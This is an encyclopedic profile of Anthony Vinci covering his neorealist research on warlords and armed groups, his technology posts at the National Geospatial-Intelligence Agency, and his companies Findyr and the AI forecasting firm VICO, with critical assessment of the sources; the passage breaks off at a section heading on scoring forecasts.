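# Anthony Vinci: scholar of armed groups, intelligence official and company founder

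## Who is Anthony Vinci, and what did his early research argue?

Anthony Vinci is a former US intelligence official who now runs VICO, a company that uses AI to forecast world events. His earliest published work was academic research on warlords and other armed groups. He earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Reed College, then a master's and a doctorate at the London School of Economics (LSE), according to *About Anthony*, his profile at Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm he advises. He received the doctorate, in international relations, in 2007.

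Vinci told Deborah Kalb in *Q&A with Anthony Vinci* (2025) that he had signed up as an intelligence officer twice. He first joined in his twenties and went to Iraq as a case officer. He later ran a technology company, then joined the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), where he became Chief Technology Officer.

Biographies from different years list different current jobs for Vinci. In 2011, Small Wars Journal's *Anthony Vinci* listed him as a national security consultant and director of the Civilian Veterans Association. Potomac Officers Club's *Anthony Vinci* dates from his time as NGA's technology chief and lists Findyr, a data company he had founded and left. A later profile, National Security Institute's *Anthony Vinci*, lists him at the investment firm Tracker Capital, after his time at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a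 Washington think tank where he is an adjunct senior fellow, wrote its *Anthony Vinci* page after his book on AI and espionage came out in 2025. By then he had also left Cerberus Capital Management and was running VICO. He still held both the VICO and CNAS posts on 26 August 2026, the date of CNAS's *From Classified to Commercial*.

### Warlords as small states

Vinci's research belongs to neorealism, a theory of world politics that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out in 1979. Neorealists start from the fact that no government stands above states. They call this condition anarchy, though an anarchic world can still be quite orderly. A state in such a world has nobody to call for help, so it puts its own survival first. When one state grows threatening, the others tend to build up their own strength, find allies, or both, and the resulting pattern is called the balance of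 power. This also creates the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions frighten the other into taking more. Neorealists treat states as "like units" because all of them have to do much the same work of defending, taxing and ruling, even though some are far stronger than others.

In his LSE thesis, *Warlords in the international order* (2007), Vinci argued that warlords deal with states and other international actors in essentially the way states deal with each other.

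Vinci defines a warlord as a non-state actor who uses military power and economic exploitation to hold a fiefdom independent of both the state and the society around it. He calls warlords "empirically sovereign" because they rule their territory in practice, whatever its legal status. In his argument, warlords also count as like units because they have to defend and supply what they hold. Their motive is to survive, and they live in anarchy because the state that ought to rule them has collapsed or cannot reach them. If these claims are true, neorealism should explain a warlord's foreign relations as well as it explains a small country's, since both will build up their own power, make alliances and go to war for the same reasons.

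Vinci's argument depends on warlords being empirically sovereign and putting the survival of their organisations first. A warlord who gets his weapons and orders from a foreign government is hardly sovereign, even in the empirical sense. One who would disband his organisation in exchange for a ministry and a pension is not putting its survival first. Most of the later scholarship that bears on Vinci's theory questions one of these two assumptions.

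Vinci tested the argument in short studies of Charles Taylor's National Patriotic Front of Liberia, the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone and the Afghan warlords, and in two long studies. The first covers Somali warlords and their relations with the United Nations and Ethiopia. The second covers the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), Joseph Kony's force from northern Uganda, and its relations with Uganda, Sudan and the Sudanese People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A), the main rebel force in southern Sudan.

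The LRA was an appealing case for Vinci because its alliances followed the pattern a neorealist would expect of states. Uganda funded the SPLM/A's fight against Sudan, and Sudan retaliated by funding the LRA's fight against Uganda, so each of the four sided with its enemy's enemy. But the same facts also fit a simpler explanation, in which Uganda and Sudan did the balancing and the two armed groups took the money. To favour Vinci's reading, one needs evidence that the LRA chose its patron and could refuse or outlast that patron's support. There is some evidence that it could outlast it, since the LRA went on fighting after Sudan later withdrew its support.

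The Somali groups gained power in both of the ways neorealists describe. Some clan militias allied with an outside backer such as Ethiopia. Others extorted local farmers and used the proceeds to buy weapons on the open market, which the thesis calls internal power cultivation.

Two years later, Vinci widened the claim from warlords to insurgents and terrorist organisations in *Armed Groups and the Balance of Power* (Routledge, 2009). The book again covers Somalia and the LRA, with a chapter on each, and adds a chapter on Al Qaeda. According to the publisher's description of the 2010 edition, armed groups seek power, whereas the thesis abstract describes warlords as seeking survival. The publisher also promises officials practical help, including on how best to deter terrorists. Deterrence follows from the theory because an opponent can threaten the power that an armed group wants to keep.

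Al Qaeda is the hardest case because it is difficult to say what it was sovereign over. Before September 2001 it had training camps in Afghanistan. Afterwards, by Vinci's later account, American attacks made any territorial base nearly impossible, and the group survived as a scattered network with shared beliefs and methods. Such a group may well want to survive, but it looks much less like a small state than a Somali warlord does, so it has less that an enemy can threaten.

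### The problems of mobilization

Vinci's thesis and book look at armed groups from the outside, as units among other units. His most practical early work, *The "problems of mobilization" and the analysis of armed groups* (2006), looks at what happens inside them. It appeared in the spring issue of *Parameters*, the US Army War College's quarterly, and the *Sudan Tribune* later reposted it.

Vinci objected to the way officers classify a new enemy as an insurgency, a guerrilla force, a militia, a warlord's following or a terrorist group, and then choose the methods that go with the label. This worked well enough when the types were stable. After the Cold War, armed groups lost their superpower sponsors, found new ways to fund themselves and changed form as they did so. Vinci doubted that anyone could say for certain whether the groups then fighting in Iraq were insurgents or terrorists. He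 proposed starting with what any armed group must do, whatever its cause: get people to fight, equip and feed them, and direct them. He left out bases and intelligence because terrorists can operate without a base camp and warlords often manage with very little intelligence.

Motivating fighters is the hardest of these tasks. Vinci borrows from the economist Paul Collier three reasons why a sensible person would stay at home. If the rebellion succeeds, everyone benefits, including those who did not fight. A small rebellion looks doomed, so nobody wants to join until it is large. And the fighting comes before the reward, which means trusting a leader to keep promises after he has won. Vinci finds four ways round these obstacles:

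- *Loyalty* to a clan, a faith, a nation, an idea, a leader or simply one's own unit. It creates enough trust for a leader's promises to count for something.
- *Safety*. Where the state has collapsed, a person may join a group he has no love for because being alone is more dangerous. This is the security dilemma again, at the level of individuals.
- *Payment*, often in loot. Only those who take part get any, even a small band can collect it, and it arrives at once, so it deals with all of Collier's obstacles together.
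- *Coercion*, from conscription to the LRA's abduction and deliberate traumatising of children. Vinci remarks that this gets around the problem of motivation without solving it.

There are also four ways to obtain supplies. A group can make or grow what it needs, steal it, buy it or receive it from a backer. Few groups can manufacture modern weapons, though several have made their own explosives. Theft is easiest where a state has collapsed and left its armouries open. It can also become something like taxation, an idea Vinci takes from the economist Mancur Olson: a bandit who stays in one place does better by taking a regular share and keeping other bandits away, because people who keep some of their crop will go on planting. Buying requires an income, which the Revolutionary United Front got from diamonds. Backers give generously but expect something in return, and Vinci concedes that groups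 which rely on them lose some of their independence. This is in tension with the thesis he finished a year later, in which independence is the first link of the chain.

Armed groups can be commanded through a tight hierarchy or a loose one. A centralised force needs discipline and equipment. The SPLM/A, for example, had a conventional chain of command and used satellite phones to hold it together. A decentralised force needs less of both, and most terrorist organisations use some version of this structure, but local commanders may drift away or break with the leadership. Leaders can reduce that risk by drilling a common set of beliefs into their followers, who will then do roughly what the leaders want without supervision. They can also work out what a group is likely to do anyway and arm it accordingly, as the Sudanese government did with the Janjaweed militias.

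Vinci's analysis mainly helps analysts tell apart groups that share a name. Outsiders called most Somali forces militias or warlords almost at random. Vinci separates forces whose men fought out of clan loyalty from those whose leader, like Mohammed Quanyare, could not count on the clan and had to build a business to pay his men. An army facing the second kind might learn more from the war against Taylor in Liberia than from the clan militia in the next district. Analysts can still use the old labels, as long as they base them on this analysis.

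Vinci's main example is the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA). The Ugandan government mistook it for a guerrilla insurgency and used the standard response, moving civilians into protected hamlets to cut the fighters off from their supposed supporters. According to Vinci, the LRA never had much local support and did not need it. The hamlets therefore did little to weaken it and alienated the civilians from the government.

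He then turns to supplies. The LRA had at first armed itself by raiding. From the mid-1990s Sudan provided equipment, some of it reportedly better than the Ugandan army's, but that support had ended by 2006. The LRA again needed a source of supplies, and it could supply itself, loot, buy, or find another backer. Vinci thinks buying was unlikely because the group controlled no natural resources it could sell. The next step would be to rule out more of these options and block the rest before the LRA could use them.

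He does not take that step in the article. His own remarks would rule out one more option, at least for guns, since he notes that even many states struggle to make modern weapons. That leaves looting and finding a new patron. A planner could use this, but it is a modest prediction that an armed group with no money will steal or look for someone to supply it. An analyst can use the method to decide where to look, but would still have to do most of the investigating.

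### A second account of the hamlets

Five years later, Vinci gave a different account of the hamlets in *Immortal Insurgencies* (2011), an article for *Small Wars Journal* about why some armed groups fight on long after they can hope to win. He argued that a group's solutions to the problems of mobilization sustain themselves. A group that has lasted has learned to replace dead recruits, captured leaders and spent ammunition, and an organisation built to do that will carry on doing it after the original cause has gone. The few groups that can also adapt are very hard to defeat.

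In Vinci's account, the hamlets succeeded in stopping the LRA from recruiting among the Acholi, Kony's own people, and together with the army's pursuit they cut the group off from its base. The LRA responded by conscripting people by force and becoming nomadic. Uganda had therefore, he argues, turned an insurgency with local roots into a raiding party that could live off any population in Central Africa.

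The two accounts disagree about whether the LRA had local support to lose, and they lead to different practical lessons. The 2006 version implies that Uganda misread its enemy and wasted its effort, while the 2011 version implies that it understood the enemy well enough but failed to anticipate what would happen next. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Vinci had already mentioned in 2006 that the LRA switched from volunteers to conscripts "almost overnight". Still, an example used to illustrate two different lessons is weak evidence for either.

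The later article improves the theory in one respect, by adding the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for the changes open to a thing given what it already is. A group with no diamonds nearby will not turn to diamond mining, and one that has mastered long-distance communication can disperse. Vinci applies the idea to UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, which replaced lost American backing with diamond sales. UNITA then no longer depended on anyone's political goodwill, and it became harder to negotiate with. Before cutting off a group's money or killing its leader, a government should therefore ask what the group would do next and whether that would be worse. Vinci even suggests that it may sometimes be better to leave a particular leader alive.

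### Objections

One of the readers who commented in *Small Wars Journal*, posting as Dayuhan, doubted the value of looking for common features among armed groups if that meant grouping things that were barely related. The same reader held that a serious insurgency nearly always points to a seriously bad government, so suppressing the group without changing the government would achieve little. Vinci replied that he had been "a bit purposefully sloppy" with the word insurgency, because groups change type too quickly for definitions to help. He also rejected the link to bad government, because bad governments are common and insurgencies are rare. That is a reasonable answer on causes, but it does less to answer the practical point. A government that people have good reason to fight will keep supplying its enemies with recruits, and recruitment is the first of the problems Vinci himself identified.

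An older argument over whether rebels fight from greed or grievance underlies this exchange. Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*, examined wars between 1960 and 1999 and found that the political and social measures most obviously related to grievance explained little about where civil war broke out. Vinci said in his thesis that he was moving away from this debate, and in his scheme loot and loyalty are two ways of recruiting fighters. The economists also moved away from it. In *Beyond greed and grievance*, Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009) turned from what rebels want to whether a rebellion is feasible, which is close to Vinci's question about how a group gets men and guns. But they compared countries to see where wars start, so their results cannot show that a group already at war behaves like a state.

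One criticism of Collier also applies to Vinci. David Keen, whose *Greed and grievance in civil war* has the same title as the 2004 paper, objects that Collier made civil war look simple by leaving out much of what matters in it, and even claimed that it is useless to ask rebels about their motives. Keen was not writing about Vinci, who cites Keen's work with approval. But Vinci also says that his analysis need not refer to a group's motivations or goals. That may be true for planning next month's operations, but it is harder to accept for a peace negotiation, where someone has to know what the other side would settle for.

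Laura Freeman agrees with much of what Vinci says. In *The African warlord revisited* (2015), she draws on his point that warlords gather wealth in order to keep followers, and that it is therefore an exaggeration to see them as mere businessmen of war. She says she would put this more strongly than he does. She disagrees with him about who counts as a warlord. For Freeman, a warlord wants control of a locality and independence from the state, while someone who wants to take over the state is a rebel. By that test, Taylor was not a warlord while he was seeking the presidency of Liberia, and the Revolutionary United Front was never a warlord organisation. The LRA is better described as a rebel group or a hybrid, though she allows that it may have slid towards warlordism as its political aims became hopeless.

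These are three of the cases in Vinci's thesis, so if Freeman is right, much of its evidence about warlords is not about warlords. This affects the 2009 book far less, because its theory covers armed groups in general and doesn't depend on whether Kony was a warlord. Freeman's wider complaint is that people use "warlord" as a term of abuse for anyone violent and unpopular. That habit continues. Peace Report's *The new warlords* (2026) applies the word to states that use force for power and profit.

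Freeman also complicates Vinci's other main case, Somalia. In the early 1990s the United Nations chose to negotiate with Mogadishu's armed warlords rather than the clan leaders, who had the legitimacy the warlords lacked. This gave the warlords a political standing they had not had before. A neorealist can fairly reply that the UN dealt with the people who held power, but the warlords looked like heads of small states partly because outsiders had agreed to treat them that way.

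Kai Thaler's *Delegation, Sponsorship, and Autonomy* (2021) tests the claim of independence more systematically. Thaler, who is not a critic of Vinci, quotes the 2009 book twice, once for the remark that the boundary between state and non-state is "a difficult line to draw" when so many armed groups take state money. He sorts relationships between armed groups and states by how much support the group receives, whether it pursues the state's aims, and which of the two is stronger. He finds that only a small subset of groups have no direct financial or strategic ties to a state. The LRA of the late 1990s would not be among them, because Sudan armed it against Sudan's enemy.

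This does not necessarily refute the theory. Many recognised states depend on foreign arms and money, and neorealists still count them as states. The theory can apply to a group that is able to survive after its patron leaves, as the LRA and Mozambique's Renamo did. Thaler describes Renamo as a creation of Rhodesian intelligence that later acquired supporters of its own. For a group that could not survive alone, such as a separatist militia that a foreign government funds and manages outright, Vinci's theory adds little to an account of what that government wants.

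Territory is a further difficulty. Reno (2017) finds that in failed states, where rebels should easily be able to seize areas to govern, many armed groups instead fight each other for control of social and commercial networks. A group that draws its power from trade routes and family ties can be strong, and can even balance against rivals, without being sovereign over any territory.

Vinci's step from survival to the balance of power is less secure than he makes it look. In the 2006 article he compares people in a collapsed state to weak powers combining against a strong one, and then says that a man will join whichever group gives him the best chance of living. These predictions differ because the safest group to join may well be the strongest, and if everyone reasons that way, the result is one dominant force and no balance. In *The Logic of Warlord Politics*, McCormick and Fritz (2009)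 use a simple game-theoretic model of alliances in which the players' goal is to win. That leaves open whether a warlord does better by opposing the front-runner or joining him, which presumably depends on how far he trusts the front-runner to share the spoils.

Some warlords also choose to stop fighting. Freeman cites the political economist Leonard Wantchekon, who argues that when a war reaches stalemate and begins to cost a warlord money, he may prefer peace and a place in a rebuilt state. States very rarely dissolve themselves on such terms. Vinci's 2011 article can account for a group that captures the government and becomes, in his phrase, a larger "survival machine", but it doesn't easily account for a leader who benefits from disbanding his organisation.

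## What did he do in government?

Vinci's second period in government, as a senior official at NGA, lasted about seventeen months, from January 2017 to July 2018.

Little is public about the first period. Intelligence Community News' *NGA appoints new director of plans and programs* calls him a former staff officer at the Defense Department in Iraq, Africa, Asia and the Middle East. In his interview with Kalb, Vinci called himself a case officer. These are usually different jobs. A case officer recruits and handles human sources, while a staff officer plans, coordinates or analyses. He may have done both. His biographies give almost no dates, units or duties. The list of places doesn't help much either, because he also did fieldwork in sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, according to the Potomac Officers Club's profile.

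### Three posts at NGA

NGA belongs to both the Defense Department and the US intelligence community. It turns data from satellites, radars and other sources into geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which shows what is where on the earth and what has changed. Soldiers, policymakers and disaster-relief agencies use the results. When Vinci arrived, the agency had more imagery than its staff could examine. In *GEOINT 2018 Symposium*, a keynote he gave as NGA's director, Cardillo (2018) said the agency had taken in more than 12 million images in a year. He had earlier estimated that it would take eight million analysts to examine by hand all the imagery NGA expected in future.

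Vinci had already been one of NGA's independent advisers. In November 2016 he met Cardillo and the deputy director, Sue Gordon, in New York to discuss using the agency's data to barter with technology companies, according to Trajectory's *NGA Offers Data for Partnerships* (2017). Under the plan, he would leave Findyr to work on the idea inside the agency.

He started as director of plans and programs on 30 January 2017. He was responsible for "future concepts and collaboration" across NGA, which suggests planning and coordination more than control of money.

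His next post, associate director for capabilities, carried much more power and let him strongly influence what NGA bought and which research it paid for. He sat on the agency's executive committee and was in charge of its offices for technology, research, contracting, financial management, program development, innovation and strategy, according to the National Security Institute's profile. DGI's *Jennifer Schnarre*, a conference biography of his successor, gives a similar list.

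He held this post for at most a little over three months, unless Trajectory magazine used an old title for him. Its article *The AI Arms Race* still gives his title as director of plans and programs at a talk on 14 November 2017, and he became Chief Technology Officer (CTO) in February 2018.

As NGA's first CTO, Vinci reported directly to the director and deputy director rather than the chief information officer. In *Here’s how one agency is redefining the role of CTO* (Pomerleau, 2018), he said he was the agency's chief technology adviser and "chief evangelist" and also handled changes that cut across its offices. The Potomac Officers Club's profile adds that the CTO made recommendations on investment, structure and partnerships. Vinci, who had previously run the offices that spent the money, now advised the people above them.

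C4ISRNET's *NGA's first chief technology officer steps down* (2018) reported that he left for the private sector on 7 July 2018, about five months after his appointment. That is a short time in a job concerned with the direction of technology, and most of the work his biographies credit to him as CTO must have started before he took the job or finished after he left. NGA (2018) promised to name a successor "shortly". It appointed Mark Munsell on 12 February, apparently in 2019, and he kept his existing job as deputy head of the agency's IT directorate, according to Intelligence Community News' *NGA appoints Mark Munsell as CTO*.

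### The Office of Ventures and Innovation

Vinci's best-documented project is an office for getting new technology into use, which he described in July 2017 in *NGA Office of Ventures and Innovation explained* (Wilson, 2017). NGA would incubate a new tool or way of working, adopt it, make it a standard programme and finally shut down whatever it replaced. Vinci saw a "valley of death" between the first trial and the standard programme, where many good prototypes stop because nobody has arranged the money, training or approvals to go further. He thought shutting down the old tool might be the hardest step, since NGA's customers often depend on it and may need years of warning.

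He was fairly modest about this work, saying that the agency was still working out what the office would be and that sometimes "the people doing it the old way are right." He later told Pomerleau that he was "actually trying to build some bureaucracy", because a prototype needs a regular route to testing and funding.

Cardillo had announced in June 2017 that David Bray, the chief information officer of the Federal Communications Commission, would run the office. Bray postponed his arrival to late September after adopting a son, then withdrew in August to lead a coalition called the People-Centered Internet, as Nextgov's *FCC CIO Won’t Head to NGA After All* (2017) reported. Christina Monaco took the job in October, according to Federal News Network's *NGA’s new CVO outlines structuring innovation throughout agency*.

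The office opened in autumn 2017, and *The Mandate to Innovate* (Monaco, 2018) describes its first year. The office took over support for oversight of NGA's purchasing, while the agency merged dozens of small programmes into a few large ones and stopped sending every contract action above $35 million to a single executive. The office also ran a contest in which staff proposed projects, and the winners got a month away from their normal duties to develop them. It gave analysts advisers who could guide a project from one stage to the next.

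NGA also began to use agreements that fall outside the normal federal purchasing rules. One went to a sole proprietor who had never contracted directly with the agency. The proprietor's software was meant to convert analysts' custom records into a standard searchable form, a tedious job analysts otherwise did largely by hand. It was still a prototype in November 2018.

Monaco wrote that the promise of NGA's several hackathons had remained "largely unrealized". She also told Federal News Network that decommissioning was a "thorny problem", for much the same reason Vinci had given. Even so, the office carried out a good part of the plan, mostly under Monaco. It is hard to tell how much of the plan was Vinci's own, since he and Cardillo both said "we created" when they spoke of the office.

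### Trading data for technology

Vinci came to NGA to pursue the idea of lending companies data in return for technology. A company would train an algorithm on the agency's imagery and could then sell the algorithm commercially. NGA would also have the right to use it, and could combine it with classified material. "If data was oil, NGA would be Saudi Arabia," he told an industry audience in June 2017. He reasoned that NGA could not invent the tools it needed by itself, a point he repeated to Swarts and Alderton (2018) in *Government Pavilion Stage Highlights*.

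In August 2017 the plan was still in its "early days". NGA was asking companies what they wanted and working through security questions with the rest of government, according to Nextgov's *NGA Wants Bleeding-Edge Tech and Talent* (2017).

The main public result was GEOWorks, a website that Cardillo launched on 23 April 2018. He called Vinci its "overall inspiration", but Monaco's office and the chief information officer's staff built it in eight weeks. Americans could sign up, look at NGA data, process it with common machine-learning tools and enter competitions. Because NGA did not want to reveal the problems its analysts were working on, the competitions used substitutes. "You figure out a proxy problem that is similar but not the same," Vinci told SpaceNews (2018). A winner might get a prototype agreement and, if the prototype worked, a contract.

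GEOWorks was much more limited than the idea behind it. NGA holds petabytes of data, but *GEOWorks Overview to the NGAC* (Spage, 2018) describes the site in June 2018 as a test version with 24 of the agency's data sets. Most of it was basic mapping data, such as terrain heights and navigation hazards, and users could not download it. Buying technology directly through the site was still only an intention in November 2018. NGA was also pursuing joint research agreements with companies, under which no money changes hands. Monaco reported broad interest in these, but said NGA had to think carefully about who would own the resulting inventions.

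NGA and the Defense Department's Silicon Valley unit also released xView, which was closer to what Vinci had described. It was then the largest public collection of labelled objects in satellite images, published so that outsiders could train detection software on it. In his speech, Cardillo presented it as the work of an NGA machine-learning team and did not connect it with Vinci.

### Recruiting data scientists

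In August 2017 Vinci also said that NGA would soon announce a programme of temporary jobs for software developers and data scientists. He compared it to the US Digital Service, which brings technologists into government for a year or two. Security clearances were the main obstacle, since they can take many months and few people with other offers will wait.

By April 2018 NGA had the Explorer Program, which offered experienced technology workers short assignments without a clearance. It also had the Data Corps, a team meant to spread data skills through the agency. It began in December 2017 with five members, had nearly 20 by April and was supposed to reach 80 by the end of September. Cardillo presented both programs as the work of Andy Brooks, NGA's first chief data scientist.

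According to the National Security Institute's profile, Vinci "established a successful data scientist hiring program" as CTO, which is partly right at best. He publicly described something very like the Explorer Program eight months before Cardillo presented it, so he probably helped plan it. But the Data Corps started before he became CTO, Brooks was doing the recruiting, and Vinci left before it was due to reach 80 members.

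### Automation

Vinci told Pomerleau that NGA aimed to automate 75 percent of its current work within five years, or by about 2023. He wanted software that could spot changes between images and identify objects, and he expected to get most of it from industry. Machines would count the aircraft at an airfield, for instance, and analysts would work out why the number had changed.

The 75 percent goal is difficult to check because Vinci did not explain how NGA would measure its work. In April 2018, Cardillo said that algorithms had already produced 75 percent of the year's 50 million indexed observations. If Vinci had meant observations, NGA would have met the goal before he described it. He presumably meant all of the agency's work, including writing and judgement, which are much harder to automate.

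NGA's actual trials had been more limited. The agency had started dozens of automation projects. In one, it trained software on past examples to recognise objects in images and enter them in a database. The trial had produced a little over 3,000 new entries, and an expert still checked the reports. Cardillo nonetheless planned to apply some form of automation to every incoming image by the end of 2018.

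Veteran imagery analysts who would have to use these tools feared for their jobs and doubted that the technology was mature enough to replace their skills, according to press reports cited in FedScoop's *NGA prepares for a future of AI-supported intelligence* (2018). NGA seems to have heeded these concerns to some extent. In 2018, it put experienced analysts in charge of its first attempt to bring the tools into daily operations, as Trajectory's *Operationalizing Automation* describes.

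### Project Maven

The Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military imagery and other intelligence data. Software trained on labelled examples picks out objects of interest, so analysts do not have to search every frame. According to the National Security Institute's profile, Vinci sat on the programme's Senior Steering Group and Executive Committee while he was associate director at NGA. No other source for this has been found, but it is plausible, since NGA had an obvious interest in Maven and Vinci oversaw its technology and research offices. The profile omits when he joined, how often the groups met and what he contributed. If he sat on them only as associate director, he did so for a few months at most.

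He therefore deserves no particular credit for what Maven became. By 2025, NGA had a lead role in it (Albon, 2025, *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*). In September 2026, eight years after Vinci left government, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven's software had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

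### AI at NGA after he left

NGA has since made AI a much larger part of its work. In 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, created new senior posts for AI standards, programmes and operations. He also asked for more money for computing power, warning that data processing could otherwise start to lag. In June 2026 Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who oversees NGA's operations, said that all new recruits had to show ability in AI and data management and that existing staff had to take training in both (Edwards, 2026, *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*). Baker was already using AI agents in his own work.

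Some of this resembles what Vinci wanted. He said in 2018 that NGA needed commercial software to detect changes in imagery, and in July 2026 the agency was looking for commercial AI to do this worldwide (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). But NGA had too many images and a growing industry to buy from, so it would probably have done this without him. Albon's article credits the 2025 plans to Whitworth and does not mention Vinci, and no other source found from 2025 or 2026 traces NGA's current AI work to his tenure.

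The later history of the posts he held is easier to trace. As CTO, Munsell produced the agency's first published technology strategy, according to NGA (2020), and NGA later made him its Chief AI Officer. The agency was still recruiting an associate director for capabilities in April 2026, according to the vacancy notice, NGA's *Associate Dir for Capabilities* (2026).

The "valley of death" between prototypes and regular programmes also remains. NGA now has a Rapid Capabilities Office, which tries to get written agreements from programme managers to take on its prototypes, according to isstracker.pl's *NGA Rapid Capabilities Office to embrace speed and risk-taking*.

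## Which companies has he founded or worked for?

Vinci founded Findyr before he joined NGA, and he founded VICO several years after he left the agency. He worked in finance in between. This section covers VICO in the most detail because he claims it forecasts better than prediction markets, and outsiders could in principle check that.

### Findyr and Leviathan Analytics

Findyr paid people around the world to collect information that nobody had put online. Vinci told the startup news site AlleyWatch that a customer would request a survey, photograph, video or piece of data from a particular place and say how much they would pay. The Findyr app then passed the request to users nearby. Craft.co's company database entry, *Findyr*, dates the firm to 2013 and places it in New York.

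Findyr recruited its collectors through local social media, advertising and universities, according to the trade publication MediaPost. Requests typically took up to 48 hours, and the company checked the results partly against satellite images. Some customers used the service to build consumer price indexes, which suits local collectors because someone has to go into shops and read the prices. Vik Panda, a team member, wrote in Product Hunt's *Findyr* that the company could reach people in over 100 countries and had customers in market research, video production, news and finance. AlleyWatch said that Fortune 500 companies used Findyr, but did not name any in its introduction.

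Vinci left for NGA at the start of 2017. Boitnott writes in *Inside one entrepreneur's mission to forecast the world before it happens* that Vinci "exited" a technology startup, presumably Findyr, but gives no terms. Findyr later merged with Leviathan, which used machine learning to analyse large data sets, and kept the Findyr name, according to Geospatial World's *Crowdsourcing app Findyr merges with Analytics and Machine Learning Experts Leviathan*. The merger was apparently in April 2018, when Vinci was NGA's Chief Technology Officer.

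Vinci's career also includes a company called Leviathan Analytics, which used AI and geospatial data to analyse global risk. Its name and work suggest it was the company that merged with Findyr, but no source found confirms this. Findyr's later history is also unclear. Craft.co lists it as active, but company databases often keep listing firms that have closed.

### Three finance firms

Vinci seems to have worked at Bridgewater, Tracker Capital and Cerberus, in that order, between leaving NGA in July 2018 and founding VICO. The available biographies do not give dates for these jobs.

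The sources also differ on what he did at Bridgewater. TechBullion's *VICO AI-Powered Event Forecasting Platform Helps Finance, Business, and Government Leaders* describes him as a member of the firm's "Core Management Team", while Boitnott says he invested there. At Cerberus he was a managing director and invested in technology, aerospace, national security and supply-chain companies. The sources found do not name any specific investment he made.

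Vannevar Labs, a defence technology company, is not one of his. Brett Granberg and Nini Hamrick founded it in 2019.

### VICO

Vinci founded VICO in 2025 with Lyndon Oh, an economist and technologist who had also been at the London School of Economics. TechBullion lists Crosslink Capital, Victoria Six Advisors, Gaingels, Multiball Capital and AIN Ventures as investors but doesn't give the amounts they invested. Its article reads like a press release, and most of the public information about VICO comes from that article or from friendly interviews with Vinci.

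VICO's users include hedge funds, insurers, other companies and government agencies, according to the show notes for AZ Tech Roundtable 2.0's *Predicting the Future* (2026), which give no names. Investors can also use VICO through the Bloomberg Terminal, a data system that many financial firms already have. This makes VICO easier to sell, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts are good.

VICO calls its product a "decision superiority platform". A user asks a question, and the software searches up to 150,000 sources for a couple of minutes before returning a probability. TechBullion gives the example of a 70 percent chance that a US recession would be announced within a year. A separate tool, the Simulator, lets users explore what might lead to an event and what might follow.

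Vinci told Boitnott that large language models are not reliable enough to do this alone, because they invent facts, handle numbers badly and give inconsistent answers. VICO therefore combines them with Bayesian reasoning, time-series analysis and several layers of checks.

Bayesian reasoning starts from how often something has happened in comparable cases and adjusts that figure as evidence arrives. Suppose an event has followed 20 percent of similar situations, or odds of 1 to 4. If today's news is twice as likely to appear when the event is coming as when it is not, the odds double to 2 to 4 and the probability rises to about 33 percent. Time-series analysis looks for patterns in figures recorded over time, such as unemployment or oil prices. The checks are supposed to clean and assess the sources before the system uses them.

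TechBullion says this process removes "all hallucinations and biases", which is not believable. A check may catch an invented source, but someone or something still has to decide which past cases are comparable, and that choice can be biased. VICO does not appear to have explained which models it uses or how it weighs their answers against the statistics.

There is good general evidence for building a forecasting system around a language model. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) collects 11 analyses by Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems compete at forecasting. The best systems built around a model improved forecasts by about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The stronger entrants tended to combine several forecasts and calculate base rates carefully. In two small experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse than others. Calling a system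 Bayesian is no evidence that it forecasts well, though these results are only weak evidence against VICO, which may do its Bayesian calculations outside the prompt.

### Superforecasters and secret information

One inspiration Vinci cites for VICO is Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, in which a fictional science predicts the behaviour of whole populations. A more practical inspiration is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what "expert" meant. His later work made "superforecasters" the usual name for people who are exceptionally good at predicting world events.

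Vinci took a procedure from this research: find a baseline, break the question into parts, run scenarios, update the probabilities and repeat. He was especially struck by the claim that disciplined forecasters using public information could outperform intelligence analysts with classified material. Boitnott writes that this convinced Vinci that forecasting could be made systematic.

Boitnott's profile gives no study, scores or number of questions for that claim, so it is best read as Vinci's account of the research. A fair comparison would require both groups to answer the same questions at the same time, and the researchers to combine each group's answers in the same way. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *Not So Fast* that teams consistently outperform individuals. A pooled forecast from amateurs could therefore beat a single analyst mainly because it was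 pooled.

Forecasting is also only part of an analyst's job, as Vinci himself says. Much of the rest is explaining what has happened and what to do about it, and an analyst could be good at this but still lose a forecasting contest. Even if the amateurs did win fairly, that would show that people can learn a good method, but not that VICO's software can carry it out.

### VICO and prediction markets

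People on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 35 cents implies a chance of roughly 35 percent. Vinci credits these markets with getting the public used to thinking in probabilities. He thinks they do well on elections, where a large group of traders resembles a sample of voters, and less well when they merely follow the news.

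VICO's clearest advantage is that it can take questions nobody is betting on. A manufacturer may need to know the chance of new restrictions on one component from one country, and there will rarely be a prediction market for that. Alexander (2026) makes the same complaint about markets in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and adds that traders exploit badly worded questions.

TechBullion also argues that inside traders and irrational users make market forecasts less reliable. But inside traders usually improve the forecast, because they know the answer and push the price towards it, although this is unfair to other traders. Irrational traders can make forecasts worse, but they also give better-informed people a reason to bet against them.

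Prediction markets are hard to beat. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) examined 1,141 resolved markets on Hypermind, another prediction market platform. When he grouped the predictions into bands five percentage points wide, the predicted and actual frequencies differed by less than one percentage point on average. His report promotes Hypermind, but he at least states how many markets it covers and how he scored them.

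### How to score a forecast

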